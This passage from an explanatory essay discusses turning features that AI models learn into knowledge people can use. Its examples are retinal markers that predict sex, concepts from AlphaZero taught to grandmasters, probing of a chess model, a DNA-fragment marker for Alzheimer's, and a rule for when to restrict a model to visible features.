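A program can do more with visible features than people can. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school* describes an earlier study of young adults, in which measurements of vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78. That corresponds to about 17% of the network's squared distance. Delavari and colleagues warn that the earlier study tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

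Part of the remainder comes from the network that Delavari and colleagues used to find candidate features. It had far fewer training images than Poplin's and did only about as well as the participants did after training. Researchers can't make a feature visible to people if their network hasn't learned it. Some of the missing signal may be near the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. In an outside dataset, Korot's model correctly classified 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease of the fovea. Delavari and colleagues measured the vessel-free zone around the fovea, but the difference they found in the first 100 photographs disappeared in the next 400.

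Useful features may also vary between groups of patients. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) reports good predictions of sex from retinal images of people with diabetic eye disease, despite a small training set. It suggests that the disease may affect men's and women's retinas differently. If so, markers identified in healthy eyes would miss part of the signal.

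To measure the remainder properly, researchers need the network's score and the marker values for the same new photographs. They could pair each man with a woman whose markers are nearly identical, then check how often the network ranks the pair correctly. A result of 50% would mean that the markers account for all of the network's ability to tell men from women. If the network still got 90% right, most of its signal would come from something other than the markers. This test can't distinguish a network that uses the markers from one that uses something that merely accompanies them. To find out, researchers could edit one marker, for example by brightening the area around the optic disc, and see whether the network's score changes.

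Some of the remaining signal may be impossible to teach. Suppose a network's AUC of 0.97 came from 1,000 independent, equally useful clues. Someone who learned ten of them would have a tenth of the network's separation between the groups and, when comparing one photograph from each group, would choose correctly 57% of the time. Reaching 66% would take 48 clues, and hardly anyone could weigh that many faint clues at once.

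### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess should be an easier subject for translation, because players can already see every piece and only have to learn a new way of using what they see. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players lack.

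They represent a concept as a list of weights $v$ on the program's internal numbers. Before each move, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. Let $z_t^+$ be its internal numbers at step $t$ of the continuation it prefers, and $z_t^-$ the numbers at the same step of a worse one. The method looks for

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\qquad\text{such that}\qquad v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for every } t$$

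The concept must be at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the worse one, and minimising the sum of the absolute weights keeps most of them at zero. (For something that a good plan avoids, the inequality is reversed.)

Many such lists would be useless to people, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system improve at similar positions and it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

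In one example, White's strongest pieces are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen away and regroups on the other side of the board, a slow plan that is the only way to keep its advantage. The researchers found such concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them, so they taught the concepts through examples.

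Their pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players tried puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and were then tested again. All four improved, but Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. It had no control group, and the correct answer was always AlphaZero's choice. The players may have learned the concepts, or just become more willing to consider moves that look unnatural. Testing them with puzzles based on concepts they had not studied would help to separate these explanations. It's also unclear how much ordinary players could learn this way, let alone doctors who have only 15 minutes.

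Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a possible limit in a different chess program that plays at grandmaster level. They could read familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Existing human concepts therefore seem to be worst at describing the most important part of the program. People may still be able to learn new concepts from the deeper layers, since the concepts that Schut and colleagues taught came from late layers of AlphaZero.

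### A marker that a laboratory can measure

People don't have to see a feature if an instrument can measure it. The company Goodfire examined Pleiades, a model that uses fragments of DNA in the blood to detect Alzheimer's disease, and found signs that patterns in how the DNA breaks up were informative. Goodfire then trained a much simpler model on fragment length alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.78. According to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, the fragments reflect biological processes such as how cells die, which makes a link to the disease plausible.

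Other laboratories can test fragment length without access to Pleiades, which they couldn't do with a pattern found only inside the network. So far, the evidence is a pilot study by Prima Mente, the company behind Pleiades, which proposed the marker. If the way a clinic stores or processes blood also affects fragment length, the marker could partly reflect the clinic, like the scanner patterns in medical images. An independent test should therefore use samples from several new clinics, each of which handles blood from patients and healthy people in the same way. Samples taken before diagnosis would be especially useful, since they would show whether the marker appears early enough to help anyone. Prima Mente is following groups of people over time, but that would not be an independent test either.

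### When to restrict and when to translate

Restriction makes most sense when it costs little accuracy and the conditions are likely to change. Suppose a restricted model is $a$ percentage points less accurate than the original on familiar images but $g$ points more accurate on images from changed conditions. It will be right more often overall if the share $p$ of images from changed conditions satisfies

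$$p>\frac{a}{a+g}$$

For the fake faces, $a$ is 1.40, and $g$ is 48.57 if the changed images are smoothed. The filtered network is the better choice once about 3% of the images are smoothed, which could easily happen on a website that compresses uploads. For the tissue images in Mouton's experiments, the same calculation gives 37%. A hospital that has checked that its equipment is stable would probably do better with the normally trained network.

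This calculation treats all errors as equal. If missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, the hospital should compare the harm from each model's errors instead of the models' accuracy. In some settings, people also need reasons they can examine. A court deciding whether a photograph is fake might accept a model that makes a few more errors if it relies on flaws in the image that both sides can see and argue about.

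Developers who know which change to expect can usually do better than removing every feature people can't see. A hospital that plans to replace its scanners can collect images from both the old and new machines and train the model to ignore differences caused by the scanners. The model can then still use any faint signs of disease. A general filter for features people can't see would remove some of those signs and might miss the scanner differences.

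There is less need to restrict a model to visible features when its predictions can soon be checked against outcomes. Doctors can check a warning of atrial fibrillation with a heart monitor within weeks, so a hospital has little reason to discard the hidden signal as long as it keeps checking. If outcomes take years to appear and conditions may change in the meantime, past accuracy is less reassuring, and a less accurate model with better-understood features may be safer. That model still needs testing under the expected changes, because visible features can also become unreliable.

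Translation is most useful when a few measurable markers account for much of the signal, or when researchers need to learn what could make a model fail. It rarely justifies replacing the model with trained observers, at least when people score 66% and the best network has an AUC of 0.97. A hospital could instead keep the network and have a program measure the known markers alongside it. If the network's scores stopped correlating with the markers at a new site, staff would have a reason to investigate before outcomes were known.
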